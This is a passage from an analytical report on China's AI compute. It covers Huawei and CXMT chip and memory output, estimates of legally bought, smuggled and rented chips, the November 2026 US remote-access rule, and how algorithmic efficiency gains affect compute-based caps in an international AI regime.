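It is thus safe to predict that China's share of chip production will stay small through 2028, and probably through 2030, but its absolute output is unlikely to stay small. In the table's lowest case for 2028, Huawei produces about 1 million H100e using only Chinese memory, over 30 times what a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP requires.

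### Why other forecasts sound higher

McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, measures the same thing as Epoch AI and gets slightly lower figures. In its middle case, Huawei makes 1 million chips in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, which gives it under 3% of Nvidia's computing power in the first year and 1% in the second. An aggressive case doubles the number of chips, and the shares become 4% and 2%. McGuire wants Washington to keep its export controls, and the figures support that position, but the result doesn't depend on choosing a low number of chips. McGuire's aggressive case for 2025 was 800,000 chips, four times an official American estimate. Epoch later estimated the same number, and Huawei's share was still about as small as McGuire had expected.

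Forecasts much more favourable to China usually measure something other than total computing power, such as wafers or finished chips. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers whether SMIC could double its production and use advanced packaging to make up for its older process. That might matter a great deal once memory is plentiful, but while high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarce, the extra processors would lack the memory they need. Counting finished chips is also misleading. In 2026 Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they will provide only a twenty-fifth as much computing power.

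Chinese designers' share of their home market can rise even when Chinese chip production doesn't. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, analysts expect them to take nearly all sales there. Suppose China buys 1 million H100e of domestic chips and 1 million of imported ones. If imports fall to about 110,000, the domestic share rises from 50% to 90%, although Chinese factories produce no more than before and the country gets 45% less compute. Part of the actual rise in share comes from falling imports. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, links the Chinese companies' gains to Nvidia's retreat.

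The brokerage Bernstein has forecast that domestic supply will exceed Chinese demand by 2028. This is compatible with Epoch AI's figures, because demand here means what customers will pay for. McGuire cites a Goldman Sachs projection that American cloud companies will spend nine times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors by 2027. On Epoch's assumed prices, Nvidia's B300 provides 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar as Huawei's Ascend 950DT. If Chinese companies spent a ninth as much and bought only Huawei chips, they would get about 3% of the computing power that American companies would get by buying B300s. China could then meet all of its own demand and still be far behind. McGuire adds that Chinese companies spend so little mainly because they can't get enough chips. If so, demand would grow along with supply.

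Revenue is an even less reliable guide to chip output while prices are rising. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei told customers components were in short supply and raised the price of the Ascend 950DT by 60%, so it can now earn 60% more from the same number of chips. The same article cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the Chinese market could reach 646 billion yuan by 2030, but we can't convert that figure into compute without knowing what a chip will cost.

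A few forecasts have China's chip output growing large sooner. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts this in 2027 or 2028 for AI processors and in 2028 for the most advanced memory. It relies on very fast growth, including a roughly twentyfold increase at CXMT in under three years. Futurum still identifies the supply of HBM stacks as the limit on China's expansion, so it differs from Epoch AI largely on how quickly CXMT can overcome that limit.

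### Other Chinese chip designers

Huawei's figures leave out Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu, Biren and several smaller companies. Epoch AI puts Huawei at about 80% of China's domestic AI compute production, which would make the national total around 1.1 million H100e in 2026, still under 5% of Nvidia's.

These companies add less to China's output than you would expect from how many there are, because they compete with Huawei for the same memory and often for the same SMIC wafers. Any memory stack that CXMT sells to Cambricon is one that Huawei can't use. They matter to the 2028 forecast mainly because Huawei's million H100e would use about two-thirds of the available Chinese HBM. If the other companies used the remaining third equally well, China would make about 1.5 million H100e in total.

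### News about Chinese memory since September

In the autumn of 2026, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, the type that brings in most of the world's HBM revenue. In late October, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), citing two people familiar with the plans, reported that the company had sent samples to several chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. Only 20% to 30% of its output met specifications, against around 70% at SK Hynix, and in tests the chips performed more like HBM3, the previous generation. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* said mass production was possible in 2027.

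At these yields, Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 may be too high. Each chip needs four stacks, so Huawei would need nearly a million good stacks in time to package them by the end of the year. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) found in late November that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet. If Huawei made none of those chips in 2026, its total would fall by 120,000 H100e, or 14%. A delay into 2027 would reduce output more, because the stockpile of foreign HBM will be gone.

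However, Huawei is shipping HBM of its own design and, Downing notes, has not named the source. A Chinese factory may be making more than outsiders know, or the stacks may contain foreign parts. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is two-thirds of the number Epoch AI thinks Chinese HBM could support in all of 2026. Either Huawei expects a much larger supply soon, or other customers will have to wait.

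The low yield also leaves room for rapid growth. If CXMT raised its yield from 25% to 70% without processing more wafers, it would make almost three times as much usable memory. Epoch AI's forecast already assumes better yields by 2028, so yield gains would raise the forecast only if they came faster than it assumes.

CXMT's decision to start production anyway supports critics who think export controls will eventually strengthen Chinese industry. A company that discards three of every four stacks would normally struggle to find customers. But Reuters reports that Chinese chipmakers have been paying several times the usual price for HBM through unofficial channels, which makes even expensive domestic memory attractive. Their purchases in effect fund CXMT while it learns to manufacture HBM. Nobody knows whether it will learn quickly enough to matter before 2030.

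### What could make output grow faster

Every forecast of low Chinese output assumes that controls on equipment and memory hold. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* argues that Chinese companies couldn't make even the chips they make today without foreign tools that the United States could control, and that Washington had done almost nothing to tighten controls on those tools. According to Patel and colleagues, Japan and the Netherlands often follow new American rules months later, or not at all, and Chinese companies use the delay to order years' worth of machines. CXMT built up a stock of tools this way in 2024, so new restrictions may take several years to reduce its output.

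Congress is considering a bill that would tighten controls to cover the more advanced DUV machines, on which SMIC depends (DIGITIMES, *US MATCH Act tightens export noose while Intel swaps debt for control*). It was still pending in early December (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026, *No Red Flags*). Controls could also become looser. In trade talks, Beijing has asked Washington to relax the restrictions on HBM, but has not asked for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. If the United States agreed, Huawei could pair foreign memory with processors that SMIC already has the capacity to make. On Patel and colleagues' figures, that would have allowed more than 5 million chips in 2026, over three times Epoch AI's estimate. Of the plausible changes, this one could raise Chinese output fastest, and it requires no technical advance in China.

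A Chinese EUV machine would eventually let SMIC make denser processors with fewer patterning passes. Beyond a working prototype, SMIC would need several reliable machines and time to design a process around them.

Huawei is trying to compensate for its lack of EUV with LogicFolding, which stacks two or more layers of processor circuits. Stacking fits more transistors above each square millimetre without shrinking them, and lets some signals take a short vertical path instead of crossing the whole die. Huawei says its first folded phone chip, in 2026, increased density by 54%. By 2031 it wants to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process, which TSMC plans to have in 2029.

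Large AI chips are much harder to fold than phone chips. At the defect rate used above, 70% of small phone dies work, so two in a stack will both work about half the time. For 800 mm² dies the chance is between 1% and 2%, not counting failures in joining them. Makers can improve those odds by testing dies first and stacking only good ones, but heat is also a problem, since an AI chip produces hundreds of watts and a phone chip about 10. Huawei doesn't plan a folded Ascend until 2030, whereas Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack denser circuits in 2028. The approach is still credible, because China can import most of the bonding machines it needs and the memory maker YMTC already uses a similar technique.

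Some developments would be good evidence that the premise is failing:

- CXMT reaches SK Hynix's yields before 2028, or puts well over 55,000 wafers a month into HBM by the end of 2027.
- Researchers take apart large numbers of new Ascend chips and find only Chinese processors and Chinese HBM, in a year when Huawei ships well over a million of them.
- Huawei cuts prices and has chips to spare for export, without a large increase in Chinese imports from Nvidia. In September it was doing the reverse. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported that it had put its foreign plans aside.
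- SMIC sells chips made with Chinese EUV machines, or Huawei ships a folded Ascend in volume, before 2030.

New products are weaker evidence that output will grow. In September Huawei moved up the launch of the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters. The new date is the first quarter of 2027 (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). At the same event, the company admitted that it couldn't make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026).

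## Chips China already holds, smuggles or rents

Chinese-designed chips supplied about a third of the compute that Chinese companies could use at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e includes 904,000 from Huawei and other domestic designers. The rest came from foreign chips that were bought legally, smuggled, or rented abroad. The fourth premise, that China has no other large source of compute, was therefore false then. How much this matters to a regime without China depends on how much of that compute the bloc can still reach.

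### Legal purchases

ChinaTalk estimates legal purchases from foreign companies at about 460,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. This is the best-documented part of the total because the sellers are public companies whose filings show roughly what they sold in China. The A100 accounts for most of the uncertainty. Nvidia sold it worldwide until the export controls of October 2022, so analysts have to guess how many went to China. Later models are easier to count because Nvidia designed them for the Chinese market, to stay just within each round of American rules.

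The H800 calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. China bought about 116,000 H800s before the US banned their export to China in October 2023. At 40% utilisation, those chips could complete four training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each at the same time in 100 days.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but very fast memory. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025. Those chips count as only 224,000 H100e, nearly half the legal total. But according to ChinaTalk, an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at answering users' requests, so the legal stock is more useful for running models than its H100e figure suggests.

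Washington has since reopened part of this trade. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, since January 2026 officials have reviewed H200 exports to China case by case instead of refusing nearly all of them. Sellers must certify, among other things, that American customers have enough supply and that safeguards exist against unauthorised remote use. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) reports that these conditions have complicated approvals and that Beijing is hesitant to buy. If sales go ahead, they could add a lot of computing power, since one customer with the reported per-customer limit of 75,000 chips could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

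### Smuggled chips

Smuggling may have brought more compute into China than legal trade. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) smuggled, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of the AI compute in China would be smuggled.

Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. One starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that about 282,000 H100e went missing or were sent to China. Two cases account for nearly 90% of these. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting chips that Epoch counts as about 141,000 H100e, and Bloomberg's reporting suggests that a Singaporean cloud company, Megaspeed, can't account for another 111,000. Courts haven't tested most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China,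 so Epoch discounts the total. It then scales the result up, assuming that investigators and journalists discover about a quarter of all smuggling, and gets a median estimate of 530,000.

The share of chip smuggling that gets detected is largely a guess. Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible, and bases its estimate partly on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud. If authorities have already found most of the smuggled chips, the true number smuggled is near the low end of Epoch AI's range.

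The other estimate starts from the market inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers that reporters have found by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then adds something for buyers who import chips without a dealer. The median is 700,000 H100e. This method is even less certain, because a seller's annual volume could be from about 200 to 12,000 chips.

ChinaTalk's median for smuggled chips is lower, at 452,000 H100e, but its range overlaps with Epoch AI's. Epoch's total is 47% higher because it counts 23% more chips and assumes that more of them are Nvidia's newer Blackwell models, each worth about 2.5 H100e. The two estimates aren't independent, since both draw on an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which estimated that 140,000 chips entered China in 2024. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000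 H100e after the Supermicro charges, so a single court case can change these figures considerably.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the difference would pay for about 180,000 H100e. This suggests that smuggling is large, but the figure can't be added to the other estimates, which may already include the same chips.

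By Epoch AI's median estimates, smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100e a year. Epoch AI doesn't predict that this will continue, because the authorities have since disrupted several large operations and legal sales may resume. How well the smuggled chips work in China is also uncertain. Nvidia doesn't service them, and ChinaTalk isn't sure that other engineers can keep large clusters of them running. They are still among the best chips in the country, and in its demand-side study ChinaTalk expects Chinese developers to rely on them for training.

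### Chips rented abroad

Cloud companies don't publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e.

The upper figure is a ceiling on China's use because it includes everything that anyone could rent. King starts with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves 16 million, and removing what American frontier developers use leaves 11 million. After a closer look at the smaller buyers, King arrives at 9 million. The lower figure comes from rentals that journalists and companies have reported. King thinks the true amount is probably close to the lower figure if those reports are accurate.

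ChinaTalk's estimate of about 1 million H100e has a 90% range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk assigns a range of sizes to each known or suspected cluster and adds an allowance for undiscovered ones. The largest uncertainty comes from a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle.

A single contract can give a Chinese company enough computing power for a very large training run. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. These are equivalent to about 37,500 H100s, enough for a training run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. The deal was legal at the time. Chinese customers have reserved much of the computing capacity in Southeast Asia under contracts of five to seven years.

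Distance is probably not a serious obstacle to Chinese companies using rented chips abroad for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts that they can, because data takes time to travel between China and a foreign data centre. But the heaviest traffic in a training run passes between chips in the same data centre, so it matters little if the engineers are far away. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises a Reuters report, says that Moonshot rents the chips it trains on and prefers overseas providers.

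Some rented chips may be in China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that Moonshot signed a contract for 32 servers with banned Nvidia chips. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are genuine, those chips should be counted with the smuggled ones, because no foreign provider can switch them off.

### Why the estimates range from 5% to 15%

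Published figures for China's share of world compute differ mainly because they include different chips. The table adds ChinaTalk's estimates one at a time and compares each running total with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

| Chips added to the count | H100e | Running total | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 460,000 | 2% |
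| Huawei | 700,000 | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Other Chinese designers | 200,000 | 1.36 million | 7% |
| Smuggled | 450,000 | 1.8 million | 9% |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 2.8 million | 14% |

Epoch AI's ownership figure of just over 5% includes only the first two rows. With Epoch's higher smuggling estimate, the final total would be about 3 million H100e, or 15%. Epoch also estimates from customs records that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in China. That estimate includes Chinese-made chips but not those in foreign data centres, so the fourth row is the closest comparison, and the two roughly agree.

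ChinaTalk's demand-side study also arrives at 2.8 million H100e, by estimating how much work Chinese AI systems do. Its steps are:

- Serving users takes 237,000 H100e running continuously.
- Chips that serve users are busy about 55% of the time, so this work needs 431,000.
- Training needs another 128,000, for a total of about 558,000.
- Only 20% of all Chinese chips are in use at any moment, because many are in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million.

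The last step multiplies the result by five, based on a 20% figure that is a judgement drawn from conversations and other people's guesses. At 30% the total would be 1.9 million, and at 10% it would be 5.6 million. The method may also count idle time twice. If the 20% already includes the idle hours of chips that serve users, it should apply only to the chips working at any given time, about 270,000 H100e on average, and the total would be about 1.4 million. The match between ChinaTalk's two studies is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

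A reader's comment on the supply-side study cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second). That equals 1.6 million H100e if officials were counting 16-bit operations, which is fairly close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China, but only 0.8 million if they were counting 8-bit operations.

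### What the bloc can reach

| Source | Chips already in use | Future supply |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases | Out of reach | The United States can refuse licences or attach conditions |
| Smuggled | Out of reach | Better enforcement can reduce it |
| Chinese-made | Out of reach | Controls on memory and chipmaking tools can slow it |
| Rented abroad | The bloc can monitor them or cut them off | The same, and it can limit chip sales to the data centres |

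About 1.8 to 2 million H100e were therefore out of reach at the end of 2025, and about 1 million were within reach. Export controls can slow the growth of the first group, but they can't recover chips already running in China.

Governments can regulate even the rented chips only if they know who uses them. ChinaTalk asked the four main American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say. It wants the US government to require cloud companies to identify their customers, a rule the Biden administration proposed in January 2024.

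A regime that cuts off every Chinese developer from rented chips reduces what they can train but gives up a means of influence over them. If the regime monitors the chips instead, the developers keep the compute, but the companies renting it out can require them to report large training runs or test their models. Nobody in the bloc can demand that of developers using a cluster in Inner Mongolia.

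### The rule of 19 November 2026

Until November, American controls mostly limited where a chip went and who owned it. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which runs American export controls, confirmed that sellers needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's overseas subsidiary. A Malaysian company could still buy the same chips and rent them to Chinese customers.

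The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of this gap. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A data centre that starts serving such customers later needs a licence too. Data centres that had such customers before the rule took effect have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue serving them. Those that continue without one face restrictions on future chip supplies, but the rule doesn't directly shut down the chips they already have.

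Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (the measure that American chip controls use) in one data centre or several linked ones. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) equates 790 million units with about 50,000 H100s, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips perform 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, about a quarter of the European threshold. They would need two and a half years to match the compute that Cunningham estimates for Kimi K3's initial training. Garcia Herrero's *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026) observes that the limit is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

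The rule also requires licences for all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what people see. Officials will review licence applications case by case, so Washington could in principle allow a rental on condition that the tenant reports or tests its models. But the rule's stated purpose is to keep American computing power from supporting foreign military and intelligence work, and does not include safety testing.

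A week before the rule, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were trying to rent more chips abroad before Washington acted. After the rule, Nvidia told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) describes data centres in the region offering their capacity to American customers. The price of renting a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, though some of that drop may have come before the rule.

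The best evidence of how much rented chips help a Chinese developer comes from The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). People familiar with Moonshot said the company usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all overseas compute. Its rival Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but one source said the rule could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later. The same source blamed part of the delay on American companies' defences against distillation.

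These are forecasts from unnamed people, and the one about Moonshot is for a complete cut-off, which may not happen. If that forecast is right, the bloc can slow Moonshot to about half its present pace but can't stop it, because Moonshot could keep training with chips inside China. Z.AI has released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three or four times that size.

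### How a stockpile ages

Suppose China had 2 million H100e inside its borders at the end of 2025, or 10% of the world total, and never added another chip. Suppose also that 5% of the remaining chips failed each year. This rate is an assumption, and ChinaTalk's totals don't account for failed chips.

The rest of the world keeps buying chips, and according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total stock eventually grows at the same rate, and China's share after *t* years is 10% × (0.95 ÷ 2.5)ᵗ. The last column below shows how many 10²⁶ FLOP training runs the stockpile could complete at once in 100 days, at 40% utilisation.

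| Years after 2025 | World stock, H100e | Stockpile, H100e | Share | Runs of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 million | 2.0 million | 10% | 68 |
| 1 | 50 million | 1.9 million | 3.8% | 65 |
| 2 | 125 million | 1.8 million | 1.4% | 62 |
| 4 | 780 million | 1.6 million | 0.2% | 56 |

After four years, the stockpile's share of the world stock has fallen by 98%, but it has lost only 19% of its chips. The pattern is the same under other assumptions. If the world stock only doubled each year, the stockpile's share would still fall to 0.5% after four years. If 15% of the chips failed each year, China would still have about 1 million H100e, enough for 36 such runs.

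Old chips also use more electricity per calculation and have less memory than new ones. An American company may replace a working chip for those reasons, but a company that can't buy a better one has good reason to keep it.

How long the stockpile matters depends on what the regime is meant to prevent. The stockpile could perform about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, several times the largest training runs of 2026. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, as Epoch AI finds they have since 2020, they will pass that level in 2027 or 2028. After that, the old chips alone couldn't match a leading American training run in 100 days, but they could still exceed a fixed cap of 10²⁶ FLOP as long as a small fraction of them worked.

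China also adds chips to its real stockpile. On Epoch AI's estimates, it would produce about 1.1 million H100e domestically in 2026, eleven times the 100,000 that fail in the first year of this example. Even without imports, the stock inside China would then rise to about 3 million H100e, while its share of the world total would fall from 10% to 6%.

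## How far better algorithms and copying can replace compute

If training a given model takes less compute each year, a stockpile of old chips becomes more useful. This is the most serious objection to the first premise, that dangerous models need a lot of compute. A developer with few chips can improve its own methods, or it can copy the methods, outputs or parameters of a developer with many.

### Two effects of better methods

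Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write algorithmic efficiency as a function, p = f(b), where b is training compute and p is the model's performance. Better methods change f, so the same compute gives higher performance. Matching AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, took 97.7% less compute in 2019 than it had seven years earlier.

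Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of such an improvement. The access effect is that a given performance takes less compute, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of compute yields better performance, so the developers with the most compute get further. Suppose that no developer can yet build a model with some dangerous capability. As methods improve, the largest developer becomes able to build one, then a medium-sized company, and eventually an individual. By then the largest developer has models that neither of the others can match.

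The access effect could make a fixed cap ineffective. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, and a regime keeps everyone below that amount. If the requirement falls threefold a year, 10²⁴ FLOP will be enough in a little over four years. If it falls tenfold a year, that will take two years. In either case, the cluster needed for a 100-day run shrinks from 29,000 H100e to 290. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold for the clusters they monitor, and developers could eventually do the training on clusters that nobody monitors. MIRI's draft treaty allows up to 16 H100e outside monitored sites. A cluster of that size would be enough for the 100-day run in almost seven years if the requirement falls threefold a year, or in a little over three years if it falls tenfold.

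Better algorithms weaken a relative lead in compute less than they weaken a fixed limit on compute, because the leader benefits from the same methods. A developer with 25 times as much compute as its rival still has 25 times as much after both adopt a better algorithm. Fast algorithmic progress is therefore compatible with a regime that aims to keep the bloc's models ahead, but not with one that aims to stop anyone from gaining a capability by limiting compute alone.

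Being ahead doesn't always protect the leader, though. Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to use their better models for defence, for instance by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. But in biology the attacker may have the advantage, since even a very good model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped to design. Some specialised biological models also need little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3.

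### The catch-up arithmetic

Suppose a leader trains a model with all its compute, and a follower has only 1/R as much. If the compute required for that capability falls by a factor of g each year, the follower can reach it when gᵗ = R, which gives

t = ln R ÷ ln g

Huawei's output in 2026 is about 1/25 of Nvidia's, and all the compute that China owns, smuggles or rents is about 1/6 of everyone else's. If needs fall threefold a year, the two ratios give:

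- ln 25 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 3.22 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 2.9 years
- ln 6 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 1.79 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 1.6 years

The follower in the second case has four times as many chips as the one in the first, but arrives only 16 months earlier. Delay grows with the logarithm of the compute gap, so each halving of a follower's compute adds the same amount of time. That is about eight months if efficiency improves threefold a year, and less than four if it improves tenfold. Export controls that halve China's compute therefore delay its access to a fixed capability by months rather than years.

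The formula assumes that the follower's compute stays constant and that it learns of new methods as soon as the leader does. If the follower's compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the two times would fall to 1.6 years and 11 months. If it learned of each method six months late, the two times would be up to six months longer. The formula also treats each side as a single developer, which makes China's position look better than it is.

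### Newer estimates of the rate

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study and is still the usual assumption. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses it to calculate that a model needing 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. Most newer estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold.

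*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares the training compute of similarly capable models from different dates to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. The estimates range from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, and the paper calls this method quite unreliable. According to Epoch AI, the paper's main statistical model gives a sixfold reduction a year.

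MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest serious estimate of algorithmic progress. For each capability level, it tracks the least compute any model has used to reach that level and measures how fast this minimum falls. The weighted average is a fall of about 60-fold a year, or a halving every two months. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong version objected that a few compute-inefficient models, mainly Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, account for most of this result.

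Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Later that month Alibaba released a version of its Qwen3 model trained with about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a hundredth as much. On Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one number, Grok 4 scores 147 and the Qwen model 146, a difference well within the margin of error. Algorithms did not improve a hundredfold in the two weeks between the releases, so Grok 4 must have used far more compute than its capability required.

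The objection is correct about how fast the best methods improve, but the higher number may still matter to a regulator. The first developer to reach a dangerous capability may use more compute than necessary, and a cap based on that amount would then fail sooner than a tenfold rate implies.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Follower with 1/25 | Follower with 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 4.6 years | 2.6 years |
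| 3-fold | The usual assumption | 2.9 years | 1.6 years |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone*, statistical model | 1.8 years | 1 year |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 1.4 years | 9 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI's catch-up rate | 9 months | 5 months |

All of these rates are uncertain. Developers seldom publish their training compute, so each estimate relies on few models. Statistical estimates often assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than one Epoch AI paper had found. Developers also tune models to well-known tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. But the estimates may also understate progress, because they mostly leave out gains from the later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, where much recent progress has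 occurred.

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. This figure is even higher than Epoch AI's best guess, but it measures the cost of running a finished model on the test, which can fall for reasons that don't help anyone train one. Chips get cheaper, and companies that sell access to models cut their profit margins. A developer can even use more training compute to lower running costs, by training a small model for longer instead of building a large one.

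*The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to separate these causes. It cites earlier findings that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 10 to 1,000 each year. The study's own estimate, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, is only about threefold a year after it limits the data to open models, to remove the effects of competition, and divides out falling hardware prices. So 13-fold is the wrong value for g in the catch-up formula, and is more relevant to how many copies of a dangerous model someone could afford to run after obtaining it.

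### Whether finding better methods takes much compute

If developers need large clusters to discover better algorithms, a country with few chips will depend on other people's discoveries. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls algorithmic progress "a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it", because more compute lets a developer run more experiments. Some evidence supports this. Developers use most of their research compute on experiments, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that modern language models, the laws that predict how they improve with size, and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI.

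Some methods also work much better at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM. The modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extrapolating the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold. Most of that gain comes from switching to the Transformer and from better balancing model size against the amount of training data. On this account, much of the apparent progress from new algorithms is the growing benefit of these two old ones as developers build larger models. Epoch AI calculates that the gain at 10²³ FLOP is equivalent to only 2.2-fold a year.

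The largest experiments used 10¹⁸ FLOP, and those with LSTMs less than 10¹⁷, so the headline result extrapolates the trend by at least five orders of magnitude. The experiments also didn't test improvements in data. Epoch AI thinks these improvements explain much of recent progress, since developers have replaced raw web pages with filtered text and text that other models wrote for training. Models improved a good deal in the year to February 2026 although training compute grew little, so the improvement is hard to explain by scale.

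The best evidence that researchers can find better algorithms with little compute comes from a study by Peter Barnett, summarised in Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). Barnett traced the algorithmic innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3 and found that researchers had developed about half of them with less than the equivalent of eight H100 chips. In total computation, about half took less than about 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s could perform in four days. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But the other half took more compute, and Scher adds that many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so someone still has to test them at scale.

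Chinese developers have found important methods themselves. In testimony to Congress titled *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) said that DeepSeek had devised a form of attention that needs less compute, and that other Chinese developers had adopted it. Attention is the step in which a model relates each piece of text to the others. Moonshot has another design that lets a model handle very long texts with much less memory. Chan attributes this focus on efficiency largely to necessity. Epoch AI agrees that scarcity encourages developers to take risks on methods that save compute, but doubts that they innovate faster than rivals who can run more experiments and pay researchers about twice as much.

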